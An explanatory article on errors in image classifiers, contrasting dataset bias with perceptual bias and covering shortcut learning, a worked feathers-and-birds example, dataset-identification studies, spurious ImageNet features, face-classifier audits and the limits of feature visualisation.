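# Perceptual bias and dataset bias in image models: errors that arise when a part stands in for the whole

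## Two sources of error in image recognition, and a worked example

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "bird" or "teapot", to a picture. Researchers have built classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and damaged buildings in satellite images. The best classifiers matched human scores on standard object recognition tests years ago, but they still make mistakes that people rarely make. The usual explanation is *dataset bias*, a difference between the images a model is trained on and the images it is used on. Another explanation is the way the model turns an image into a decision. A model that treats feathers as proof of a bird will label a feather boa a bird, and it may do so even if its training images represent the world accurately.

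Fabian Offert and Peter Bell, who study machine vision from a humanities perspective, introduced the term *perceptual bias* for this second problem. They define it as the gap between how we reasonably expect a vision system to represent the visual world and how it actually does. In *A sign that spells*, Offert and Phan (2024) argue that criticism of datasets has obscured the part that models play. They also give a practical reason to examine models, which is that image collections have grown so large that critics can search them only with software, and the search tool for LAION, one of the best-known collections, itself runs on an image model.

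### Training and testing a classifier

Developers start with a large set of images that people have labelled. The model is a network of simple computing units with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image and produces a score for every possible label. A formula called the loss function measures how far those scores are from the right answer, and an optimisation procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many passes through the images, the scores are mostly right, though nobody has written down the rule the model uses to distinguish a bird from a teapot.

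Most of the research uses two families of model. A *convolutional neural network* (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to small neighbourhoods and its later layers combine their results. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and can relate distant patches from the first layer. The architecture, training objective and training procedure make up the *learner*, which is everything besides the images and labels that shapes the trained model. Every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the training images equally well. A learner needs this bias because more than one rule always fits a finite set of images.

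To test a model, developers usually set aside a random share of the images before training, then count how many the trained model labels correctly. The training and test images therefore come from the same distribution. If the images the model is later used on also come from that distribution, the training set is *representative data*. A good test score is evidence that the model's rule works on more images of the same sort, but not evidence of which rule the model has learned.

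### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues made this ambiguity central to a general account of why models fail. They trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

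At least three rules would have fitted those training images: the shape of the object, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same researchers, stresses that nothing in the training set-up favours shape, although people assume that shape is the point of the exercise. The rule a network learns depends on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that their network had no convolutions, and that a convolutional one could not have taken this shortcut, so it would have learned a different rule from the same images.

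"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules by which tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training images. Others fit the training images but fail on new images from the same distribution, which is overfitting. A *shortcut* works on both but fails on images that differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution works on all three, though the paper acknowledges that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging.

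In one of their cases, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In another case, a model recognises a cow on grass but misses it on a beach.

The token is an accident of how the scans were collected, but cows do stand on grass most of the time. Even a larger or perfectly representative set of photographs will therefore contain that regularity. Geirhos and colleagues call both kinds of regularity dataset bias. On the narrower definition given above, the grass is dataset bias only if the model is used on cows that stand somewhere else. Geirhos and colleagues also count the training data as part of a model's inductive bias, alongside architecture,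 loss function and optimisation. That suits an account of everything that makes a rule easy to learn, but it is less helpful for working out whether the images or the learner caused an error, so the definition of the learner used here leaves the data out.

### Feathers and birds

An example with invented numbers shows how a rule based on a wrong definition of a bird can still give the correct answer almost all the time. Suppose a developer has 10,000 representative photographs and wants a classifier to detect birds in them. Birds appear in 1,000 of the photographs, and feathers are visible in 980 of those. The other 20 show silhouettes against the sky and newly hatched chicks. The remaining 9,000 photographs show no bird, but 45 of them show feathers on boas, dusters and headdresses.

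The rule "feathers means bird" gets 65 photographs wrong: the 20 birds without visible feathers and the 45 feathered things that are not birds. That makes it 99.35% accurate, while answering "not a bird" every time would score 90%. If the developer holds back 2,000 photographs at random as a test, the rule will make about 13 mistakes on them, and the developer will see no reason to worry, even though the rule is wrong about every boa and every bare chick. On ten million photographs with the same proportions, the rule would still be 99.35% accurate and would make 65,000 errors.

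The developer might try to fix this by making feathers uninformative. Since 98% of the birds have visible feathers, 98% of the 9,000 other photographs would need them too. That is 8,820 photographs, when the real figure is 45. A learner could then gain nothing from feathers alone, but nearly every photograph of a teapot, street or face would include feathers. The set would no longer be representative, because the regularity the developer removed is true.

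### Three causes of the same mistake

A boa labelled "bird" does not reveal why the model went wrong. To separate the possible causes, the example needs a second cue. Let it be the bird's body: head, wings, tail and legs in their proper arrangement. Suppose the body is visible in 990 of the birds, the exceptions being ten close-ups of plumage, and also in five photographs of smooth statues and decoys. The same 10,000 photographs then divide like this:

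| Visible in the photograph | Birds | Not birds | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers and a bird's body | 970 | 0 | bird |
| Feathers only | 10 | 45 | not a bird |
| A bird's body only | 20 | 5 | bird |
| Neither | 0 | 8,950 | not a bird |

The best possible classifier with these two cues gives the more common answer in each row. It makes 15 errors, on the ten close-ups and the five statues and decoys.

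Skewed data can cause errors even in this ideal classifier. If the developer had gathered the photographs from nature magazines and missed the 45 boas, dusters and headdresses, every remaining photograph of feathers without a body would show a bird. The best answer in the second row would change to "bird", and in use the classifier would mislabel all 45 objects. This error comes from the data, not the learner, and adding the missing photographs corrects it.

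If the learner is trained on the full set and still adopts the feathers rule, it makes 65 errors, while the best possible classifier would make 15. The photographs already contain the information needed to avoid the other 50, so adding more of the same kind would not fix the problem. This is *excess reliance*, which means using a feature more than the best possible classifier would on the same data.

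The feathers rule can also be justified. If every photograph were so small or so tightly cropped that the body was not recognizable, feathers would be the only cue. Of the 1,025 photographs with feathers, 980 (95.6%) show birds, so "bird" would be the right answer whenever feathers appear, and the rule's 65 errors would be the fewest any classifier could make. The boa would still be labeled a bird, but this would be correct statistical use of a predictive part, and neither a fairer sample nor a different learner would improve on it.

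*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that may help explain why a model would rely on feathers when the body is the better guide. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the correct label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the image. In the invented set, the body is more predictive, since a rule based on it alone would be 99.85% accurate. Feathers are plausibly more available because they repeat across the animal's surface, so a model can detect them from a small region. To recognize the body plan, it must relate regions that are far apart.

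Hermann and colleagues also explain why a classifier can be right to rely on a weaker cue. When two features occur together, as feathers and bodies do, the statistically optimal classifier may use both. The researchers therefore count as bias only the reliance that exceeds the optimal classifier's. In the table, 20 of the 25 photographs that show a body without feathers are of birds, compared with all 970 that show both, so a good classifier should be more confident when both are visible.

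Excess reliance is the measurable counterpart of perceptual bias, but it depends on what the data support, whereas perceptual bias depends on what people expect. With the cropped photographs, a user who assumed that the classifier recognised whole birds would be wrong, so there would be perceptual bias but no excess reliance. Human expectation is also not always the right standard, because in medical work, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the aim may be to do better than people.

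### What counts as a shortcut

Whether the feathers rule is a "shortcut" depends on the definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report that the field still has no unified formal definition, and describe three in use. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure when the data distribution changes. The second definition requires that the link between feature and label be non-causal. The third covers features that tiny, deliberate changes to the image can overturn. The second fits grass and cows well but fits feathers badly, because a bird has feathers as a result of being a bird.

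Some definitions don't count the feathers rule as a shortcut when the data are representative. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on automatically choosing the right algorithm for a problem, defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer during training but not in deployment. If training and deployment share one distribution, no feature can meet both conditions, so no shortcut can exist. This kind of definition covers dataset bias but has no term for excess reliance.

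Li and colleagues propose a definition that needs no change of distribution. They compare two features by looking at pairs of images on which the features disagree. Suppose one of the features is feathers and the other is a perfect "core" feature that always matches the true label. The first group of pairs then holds images of the same class that differ in feathers; the second holds images of different classes that agree in feathers. For each group, take the share of pairs to which the model gives matching labels and subtract the share whose true labels match. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two results:

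bias = (S_core − S_feathers) / 2

The feathers rule never gives matching labels to the first group, whose true labels always match, so S_feathers = 0 − 1 = −1. It always gives matching labels to the second group, whose true labels never match, so S_core = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the highest possible value. So the rule, applied to these photographs, is not a shortcut under one 2026 definition but is the most extreme kind under another.

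The broader definition also has a drawback. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model whose accuracy is strictly between zero and one has some shortcut relative to it. The ideal classifier in the table would therefore have a shortcut, because it makes 15 unavoidable errors. Neither definition distinguishes relying too much on a cue from correctly using an imperfect one. Doing so requires a comparison with the best possible classifier. Hermann and colleagues note that in everyday usage, researchers treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms, but tend to use "spurious" for accidents in a badly built dataset and "shortcut" for features that a model picks up easily.

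### Parts, surfaces and surroundings

It is often more useful to describe which cues a rule uses and leave open whether it relies on them too much. A *part-for-whole shortcut* identifies an object from one of its parts or its surface, such as a bird from its feathers or an elephant from its wrinkled grey skin. A *context shortcut* identifies an object from its surroundings, such as a duck from the water around it.

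Parts and surfaces belong together because the boundary between them depends partly on scale. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggests thinking of texture as shape at a fine scale. Shape also divides by scale. *Local shape* is the contour within a small region, such as the curve of a beak, and *global shape* is the arrangement of the whole object. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) concluded that the CNNs they tested had some access to local shape, in the form of relations between edges, but none to global shape.

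To find out which cue a model follows, researchers often use a *cue conflict*, a test image whose cues point to different classes. The best-known example is a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues describe standard networks that label this image an elephant. Researchers disagree about how far such images support the general claim that CNNs are biased towards texture, which *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects.

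Part-for-whole rules are also called "metonymic", after metonymy, the figure of speech in which one thing stands for a related thing. Strictly, using a part to stand for its whole is synecdoche, which most writers treat as a kind of metonymy. *ChainNet* (2024), a project that annotates the senses of English words, also classifies it this way and gives "wheels" for a vehicle as the example. The linguist Ken-ichi Seto argues that the two should be kept separate, and that people mix them up because they confuse being a part of something with being a kind of something.

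Recent work on vision transformers uses "metonymic" in other senses. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how models recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as anger in a picture of a face and a flame. It traces the computation inside the models and finds that features for concrete objects come before the abstract label and help to produce it. A flame is not part of anger, but without such a stand-in the model would have little to recognise, so here the substitution helps it get the answer right.

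Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, use "visual metonymy" in yet another sense, to mean that a model's internal description of one part of an object also carries information about the rest. They took the features that a model computes at one part of a bird and used them to predict attributes of other parts. With DINOv3, a widely used vision transformer, these features did almost as well as features from the part whose attributes were being predicted. Since real birds with a certain beak may also tend to have certain legs, the researchers compared these results with a set-up that hides the other parts before the model processes the image, so that no information can leak between them. Their finding concerns where a model stores information and does not establish that any single part decides the label.

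Context shortcuts, like the feathers rule, help on average but mislead in exceptional cases. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes a building's surroundings as both informative and a potential shortcut, because neighbouring objects usually share a class. For example, the state of the houses next door misleads a model when it assesses the one house left standing.

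Evidence for one kind of shortcut is not evidence for the other. A photograph of a cow on a beach changes the surroundings but not the cow's hide, horns or outline. If the model fails on it, this suggests that the model relied on the missing grass, but not whether it recognises cows by their hide or by their whole form. The cat in elephant skin tests whether a model relies on surface or outline, and does not test the effect of the background. Remedies are also specific to one kind of shortcut. For example, cutting a duck out of its pond removes the water but keeps the feathers. Aniraj and colleagues observe that researchers have extensively studied background bias and developed methods to suppress it, but have paid comparatively little attention to information leaking between parts of the object itself. In their experiments, even models with improved locality, whose features stay closer to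 the matching region of the image, mixed information between parts.

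## Evidence from datasets: errors that come from skewed collections of images

Dataset bias cannot be measured by comparing a collection of images directly with the visual world. As Torralba and Efros (2011) explain in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, any sample of the world used for the comparison would itself be a dataset and might be biased too. Researchers therefore compare datasets with one another. If two collections were both fair samples of the same world, nobody should be able to tell which one an image came from.

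### Guessing where an image came from

For a game called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets popular at the time and trained a simple classifier to name the source of each image. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and it was still improving as they added training images. Some of this accuracy was to be expected, because some collectors had wanted city streets and others single objects, so they repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were especially common in Caltech-101, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked part of the car in LabelMe.

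Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of naming the dataset an image came from, using much larger collections that their makers had hoped would be more diverse. Their main test used YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from a web archive). After training on a million images from each, a modern CNN named the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then added three more datasets and tested all 20 sets of three, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. With all six datasets together, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the main test.

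A control experiment rules out memorisation as the explanation. Liu and He split one dataset at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could memorise a small training set perfectly, but on new images it did no better than chance. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to identify those differences in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They removed most of the information from the images and trained a new network on what was left. They used the same three datasets, so random guessing would again be right 33.3% of the time.

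| What the network receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| A map of distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| A map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
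| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

Nearly every kind of information helps a network identify which dataset an image came from, at least to some extent. Even the average colour helps, because YFCC's photographs are darker. Shuffling 16-pixel-wide squares of each image barely lowered accuracy, so a network can recognise a dataset without seeing how whole objects are arranged. These accuracies show what a network can learn from each kind of information alone, but not which kind the original network relied on.

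Zeng and colleagues also report that YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has products and digital graphics on plain backgrounds. They trace this partly to Flickr users uploading landscapes and personal photographs, and to DataComp's makers keeping images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show a single object. The skew can also spread to new images. When Zeng and colleagues trained an image generator on each dataset, a classifier could identify the source of the generated pictures 77.6% of the time.

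### Subject matter or traces of resizing

In Liu and He's experiments, a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4% accuracy, far above the human average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network had learned subtle differences in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, offer an explanation based on image resizing rather than content. Many images in DataComp are about 100 pixels across, while many in CC are about 640. Researchers resize them all to the same dimensions before training, but enlarging a small image leaves different traces from shrinking a large one.

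To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures at both sizes and gave them to three networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from. The networks assigned 75–83% of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp and 49–57% of the 640-pixel ones to CC. In another experiment, they shrank every image to 112 pixels and then enlarged it, to make the traces more alike. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, but shrinking an image also removes detail, which may account for part of the fall.

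They then tried to measure differences in content without training on dataset labels. They described each image using features from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, and sorted the images into three groups by similarity. The groups matched the three datasets for only 46.95% of images, so they concluded that the datasets differ much less in content than earlier work implied.

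The textures are good evidence that resizing matters, but the grouping probably understates the differences in content. Sorting by similarity picks out the biggest divisions among the images, such as people versus landscapes, so the groups can match the datasets poorly even when two collections contain very different proportions of each. Resizing is also a hard way to explain the results Zeng and colleagues got from written descriptions, since a description should carry few traces of a picture's original size. Both teams also found much the same themes. Among the images that Saleknia and Sabokrou's method grouped correctly, YFCC's were mostly outdoor scenes and DataComp's were mostly commercial pictures.

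*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) applied the game to chest X-rays from four public collections, three from the United States and one from Spain. The source of an image can matter a great deal in medicine, as it did for the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. Dack and Dai cropped the scans to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markings from the equipment usually appear. Their best network still scored 99.28 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. When they replaced each scan with thin outlines of the organs and bones, it scored 88.62. They suggest that hidden demographic differences between the patients may contribute. Another possibility is that the program that drew the outlines made different mistakes on different collections.

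These networks learned to identify the source of an image because they were trained to do so. A network trained to detect pneumonia benefits from the same cue only if pneumonia is more common in some sources than in others, and even then it may rely on something else. Success at the game shows that the collections differ and that a network can detect the difference, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained for another task uses that difference.

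*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes earlier work that kept the ordinary object labels but tested classifiers on regions of an image that contained none of the object. If a classifier can still name the object, something in the background must indicate what it is. The problem was much worse in datasets made under controlled conditions, such as COIL-100's household objects on a black background, than in web photographs such as ImageNet's. However, a classifier that can use the background when it has nothing else may not do so when the object is visible.

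### What happens when a classifier leaves its dataset

Torralba and Efros also measured how these differences affect performance. They trained a classifier on each of six datasets to find images of cars, then tested each classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above those without. Classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own dataset and 27.5% on the others. The one trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%.

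That fall is partly due to how easy Caltech-101's own test is. For images of people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets (33.9%) than on ImageNet (20.7%), because two of the other test sets were much easier. Holding the test fixed and varying the training set gives a fairer comparison. On the car images of SUN09, a collection of scenes, the classifier trained on SUN09 scored 28.2%, while those trained on other datasets averaged 10.6%. Liu and He found the same pattern in modern collections. On each of their six datasets, the model trained on that dataset did best.

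Torralba and Efros suspect four causes of dataset bias. Collectors prefer certain kinds of image (selection bias), photographers take similar pictures of the same object (capture bias), and people label the same thing differently (label bias). The fourth, negative set bias, concerns the images that do not show the object, such as the pictures of boas and dusters missing from the nature magazines in the feathers example.

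"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) examines whether datasets include a wide enough range of images without the target object. Torralba and Efros trained car detectors on each of six datasets, then tested them against non-cars from all six instead of just their own. Performance dropped by 16–20% for three of the datasets and little or not at all for the rest. Detectors trained on those three apparently mistook objects in the other datasets for cars because their training images had not included similar non-cars. The paper makes a similar point about boats. Since boats are nearly always on water, a model needs many pictures of rivers and lakes without boats to learn to recognize the boat rather than the water.

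They also considered whether the algorithms were to blame, since people grow up in limited surroundings and still learn to recognise things elsewhere. They answered that if a dataset's only cars are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. That is true of extreme gaps, but most datasets have smaller ones. Keeping the learner fixed and changing the data shows that the data affect the errors, but not how much better another learner would have done with the same images.

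### Bird feeders and hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for misleading cues that trained classifiers use. They searched ImageNet, whose standard version has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, for features that often appear with an object but are not part of it. They call such a feature *harmful* if it alone can make a classifier name the object when the object is absent.

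Just before it produces its scores, their network summarises an image as 2,048 numbers. The score for "hummingbird" is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The researchers took the weighted numbers for all the training images in a class and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. This let them rewrite the score as a sum of contributions, one for each direction, or component:

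score = constant + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

A component often corresponds to a subgroup of the training images, such as hummingbirds at feeders. To see what a component responded to, the researchers started with a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to increase that component's contribution. They did this for the 128 most variable components in each class and kept the ten whose generated images the network scored highest for that class. A person then compared each generated image with the five training images in which the component was strongest, using heat maps of the regions that mattered. If the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, and the training images and heat maps confirmed this, the person marked the component as spurious. Going through all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the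 results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

One of the images generated for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. Feeders were visible in about 15% of the class's training images, and parts of feeders in another 15%. The researchers then searched a collection of 9 million web images and Flickr for real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and found examples that four different networks all labelled "hummingbird". The networks also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Anglers' fingers similarly lead networks to predict one of ImageNet's fish classes. Because the search kept only photographs that fooled the networks, it shows that these errors happen but not how often.

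An empty feeder has no correct label among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and in the training set such feeders appear only in hummingbird pictures. With that data, even the best possible classifier might answer "hummingbird". The networks also answered "hummingbird" for photographs of bees on a feeder, which is harder to excuse because "bee" is one of the classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that these errors come mainly from the training set, because different networks make the same mistakes. They tested this further with 75 photographs for each of 100 features, each showing the feature without the object. Their score is the probability that a network rates a genuine picture of the class above one of these photographs, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. ConvNeXt-L, a CNN, scored 0.803 after training on standard ImageNet, and 0.910 when it had first trained on a larger version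 that has separate classes for things like bird feeders and eucalyptus.

Better data clearly helped but did not eliminate the error. The network also made a difference. Among three ordinary networks trained only on standard ImageNet, scores ranged from 0.803 to 0.882, so some depended on the misleading features less than others despite having the same images. Subtracting the spurious components' positive contributions from the class scores, without retraining, raised ConvNeXt-L's score slightly, to 0.819, and left its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images at 84.8%. At least a little of its reliance on those features therefore did not improve its accuracy, as one would expect if that reliance was excessive.

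### Faces

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one prominent face dataset and 86% of another. They then assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used them to test commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but did not exceed 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

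In a follow-up audit published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. The audits showed who was misclassified most often and that companies could reduce the errors, but because the researchers tested finished products from the outside, they could not determine how much of the problem came from the training images.

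*Biased Heritage* (2025), a paper on recognising facial expressions, distinguishes representational bias, where a dataset has too few images of some group, from stereotypical bias, where groups are unevenly spread across the labels. For example, AffectNet, a dataset of facial expressions, has more women labelled happy and more men labelled angry. A model trained on it could use signs of a person's gender as a cue to their mood, even if the dataset had equal numbers of women and men overall.

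### Camera and viewpoint

Photographers introduce their own biases. Torralba and Efros noticed that almost every mug in a Google image search had its handle on the right. People also tend to centre the object in the frame, and *Corner Cases* (2025) scores every ImageNet class for how strongly its pictures favour certain positions and sizes. *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance* (2025) examines how a classifier performs in the extreme case where one colour, size or viewpoint is missing from its training set.

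The paper examines this with a thought experiment about a machine that sorts LEGO bricks on a conveyor belt under a fixed overhead camera. There are 6,800 kinds of brick, counting colours separately. Each can rest in about three poses and at 72 angles on the belt, which makes 1,468,800 possible images. In the thought experiment, a network trained on all of them makes fewer than 18 mistakes per million, to match the manufacturer's reported defect rate. The developers then retrain it with one value of one attribute missing from the images.

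Leaving one angle on the belt out of the training images does no harm, because the developers can rotate the other images to fill the gap. Leaving out every brick with a certain number of studs could add about 1.9% error. Leaving out yellow, one of six standard colours, would add 16.7%, since the network would get the colour of every yellow brick wrong. Missing three-dimensional poses are also serious, because rotating a flat image cannot supply them. A cube has 26 distinct kinds of view, showing one, two or three faces, and nine of them are missing if one face never appears in training.

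The paper argues that a network cannot build yellow out of the colours in its training data because yellow is a primary colour, but digital images encode yellow as a mixture of red and green light. A simpler reason is that no training image shows a yellow brick labelled "yellow", but that applies equally to green, which the paper expects the network to recover. The argument about pose is stronger, though it also depends on the learner. A learner built to assume that objects are symmetrical could guess the hidden face of a cube, but not the hollow underside of a brick. The paper also reports tests of several leading classifiers on a new dataset, and concludes that some biases of this kind cause difficulty in practice.

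Real datasets usually contain some examples of an unusual viewpoint or camera setting, but few. *SNAP* (2025), a benchmark for the effects of camera settings, describes earlier work in which the performance of object detectors varied between settings with different numbers of training images. But rare settings may also produce worse pictures, such as dark or blurred ones, so rarity may not be the cause of a low score. *Geometric Origins of Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks recognise some classes much better than others even after training on balanced datasets.

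## Evidence from images generated out of the model

Researchers can also study a trained network by generating images from it. Neuhaus and colleagues, for example, adjusted a grey image to raise the score for "hummingbird" and got a bird feeder. Offert and Bell based their case for perceptual bias on this technique, known as *feature visualisation*. They argue that its pictures make sense to people only because researchers add constraints that do not come from the network.

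### From noise to a legible picture

In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. In feature visualisation, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The researcher picks one unit in the network, such as the one that produces the score for "fence", and feeds in an image of random noise. The strength of the unit's response is its activation. For every pixel, software calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the activation, then shifts all the pixels a little in the helpful direction. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one such step as

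x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the activation and η sets the size of the step. The process continues until small changes no longer help. The result may not be the strongest possible response, and a different patch of noise can lead to a different picture.

Without further constraints, the final image activates the unit strongly but still looks like noise to a person. Researchers therefore alter the image between steps. They may blur it, smooth out differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift it by a few pixels so that only patterns that activate the unit in several positions survive. For their images, Offert and Bell ran 2,000 steps at each of three resolutions and applied a smoothing filter every 20 steps.

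Researchers can constrain the image more strongly by using a second network, a generator trained to produce realistic images. They adjust the generator's input instead of the pixels, so every candidate image comes from the generator. This removes the noise but limits the results to the kinds of image the generator learned to make.

### Perceptual bias in form and in meaning

Offert and Bell use the term *perceptual topology* for the inductive biases that determine how a vision system can represent the world. They find that this topology differs from what people expect in both the form and the meaning of the generated pictures.

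The bias in form appears in the pictures generated without constraints. These consist almost entirely of high frequencies, which are changes from one pixel to the next, and have no structure that a person can see. Offert and Bell suggest that these pictures may still be the closest possible pictures of what a unit has learned, and they connect this with CNNs' preference for texture over shape.

Smoothing makes the pictures easier to read, but those made from units deep in the network often mix pieces of different things. Some mixing is expected, because a unit for "dog" has to cover many breeds and angles. Offert and Bell, who compare the result to a Cubist painting, argue that this variety doesn't explain all of the mixing. People see an object as one connected thing in space, whereas a CNN spreads its aspects over many units and reuses those units for other objects. According to Offert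 and Bell, this loss of spatial coherence is part of how the network can recognise objects at all.

The two kinds of constraint hide the two kinds of bias. Smoothing gives a picture a more natural balance of coarse and fine detail, and a generator gives it separate, coherent objects. Offert and Bell conclude that more legible pictures show less of the model. They regard feature visualisations as illustrations rather than traces like photographs, and call them "technical metapictures", adapting W. J. T. Mitchell's term for pictures about pictures.

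Constraints add information to a generated image, but an image made without them does not necessarily show what the unit has learned. It is an image to which the unit responds very strongly. A unit that responds to birds in photographs might respond even more strongly to a pattern of static that no camera would record. The static is good evidence of perceptual bias, since few users would expect a bird detector to respond to it, but much weaker evidence that the network relies on such patterns when it labels photographs.

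### Fences and sunglasses

Offert and Bell also used feature visualisation to look for problems in a dataset. They generated pictures for the units that score classes in InceptionV3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, then selected by hand some of the pictures that showed unexpected properties of the data.

The image generated for "fence" contained the geometric pattern of a fence and what looked like people confined behind it. Offert and Bell looked through the 1,300 training images for the class and found some such scenes, but not many. They infer that the classifier will give a photograph of a fence a higher "fence" score if there are people behind it. To test this, they would have had to compare its scores for similar fences with and without people.

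Offert and Bell also ran a Google reverse image search on one photograph from the class, in which the person was more prominent than the fence. The search returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing. They think Google's algorithm is probably connected to ImageNet, though they say this can't be verified. But the photograph did contain a fence, so the search could have returned that entry without any such connection.

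The image generated for "sunglass" mixed glasses with body parts and reflected landscapes, because many of the training images were close-ups in which the lenses reflected the surroundings or the photographer. Offert and Bell first took the landscapes for deserts, but the training images showed that they were wrong. They give this as an example of how much the interpretation of such an image depends on the viewer.

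Both cases expose dataset bias. Offert and Bell used the generated pictures to get an idea of what to look for, then confirmed or corrected it by checking the training photographs. Because they chose the pictures by hand, the cases do not show how often the method finds a real skew or suggests a false one. They also do not show that the skew causes the classifier to make more mistakes.

### How far the pictures can be trusted

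Even a perfect picture of what excites a unit most is little help in predicting its response to other images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a viewer who knows which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If they are 1 and 0, a guess of 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. No way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could share both extremes and respond very differently to other images. This holds even if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the usual way.

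A picture full of feathers would therefore not show how the "bird" unit responds to a featherless chick. The unit might not respond to the chick, or it might respond to a bird's body almost as strongly as to feathers. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and real units may be more predictable.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary network, Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network handles cats, it should excite much the same units as photographs of cats. They compared the units excited in each layer, using a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored about 0, which means the units excited by a visualisation of a cat matched those excited by a photograph of a cat no better than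 the units excited by a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose in the last third.

The researchers used a standard method with constraints, so their result supports Offert and Bell's distrust of legible pictures. In separate experiments, they altered networks so that the visualisations changed completely while performance on photographs hardly changed. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence, such as dataset images.

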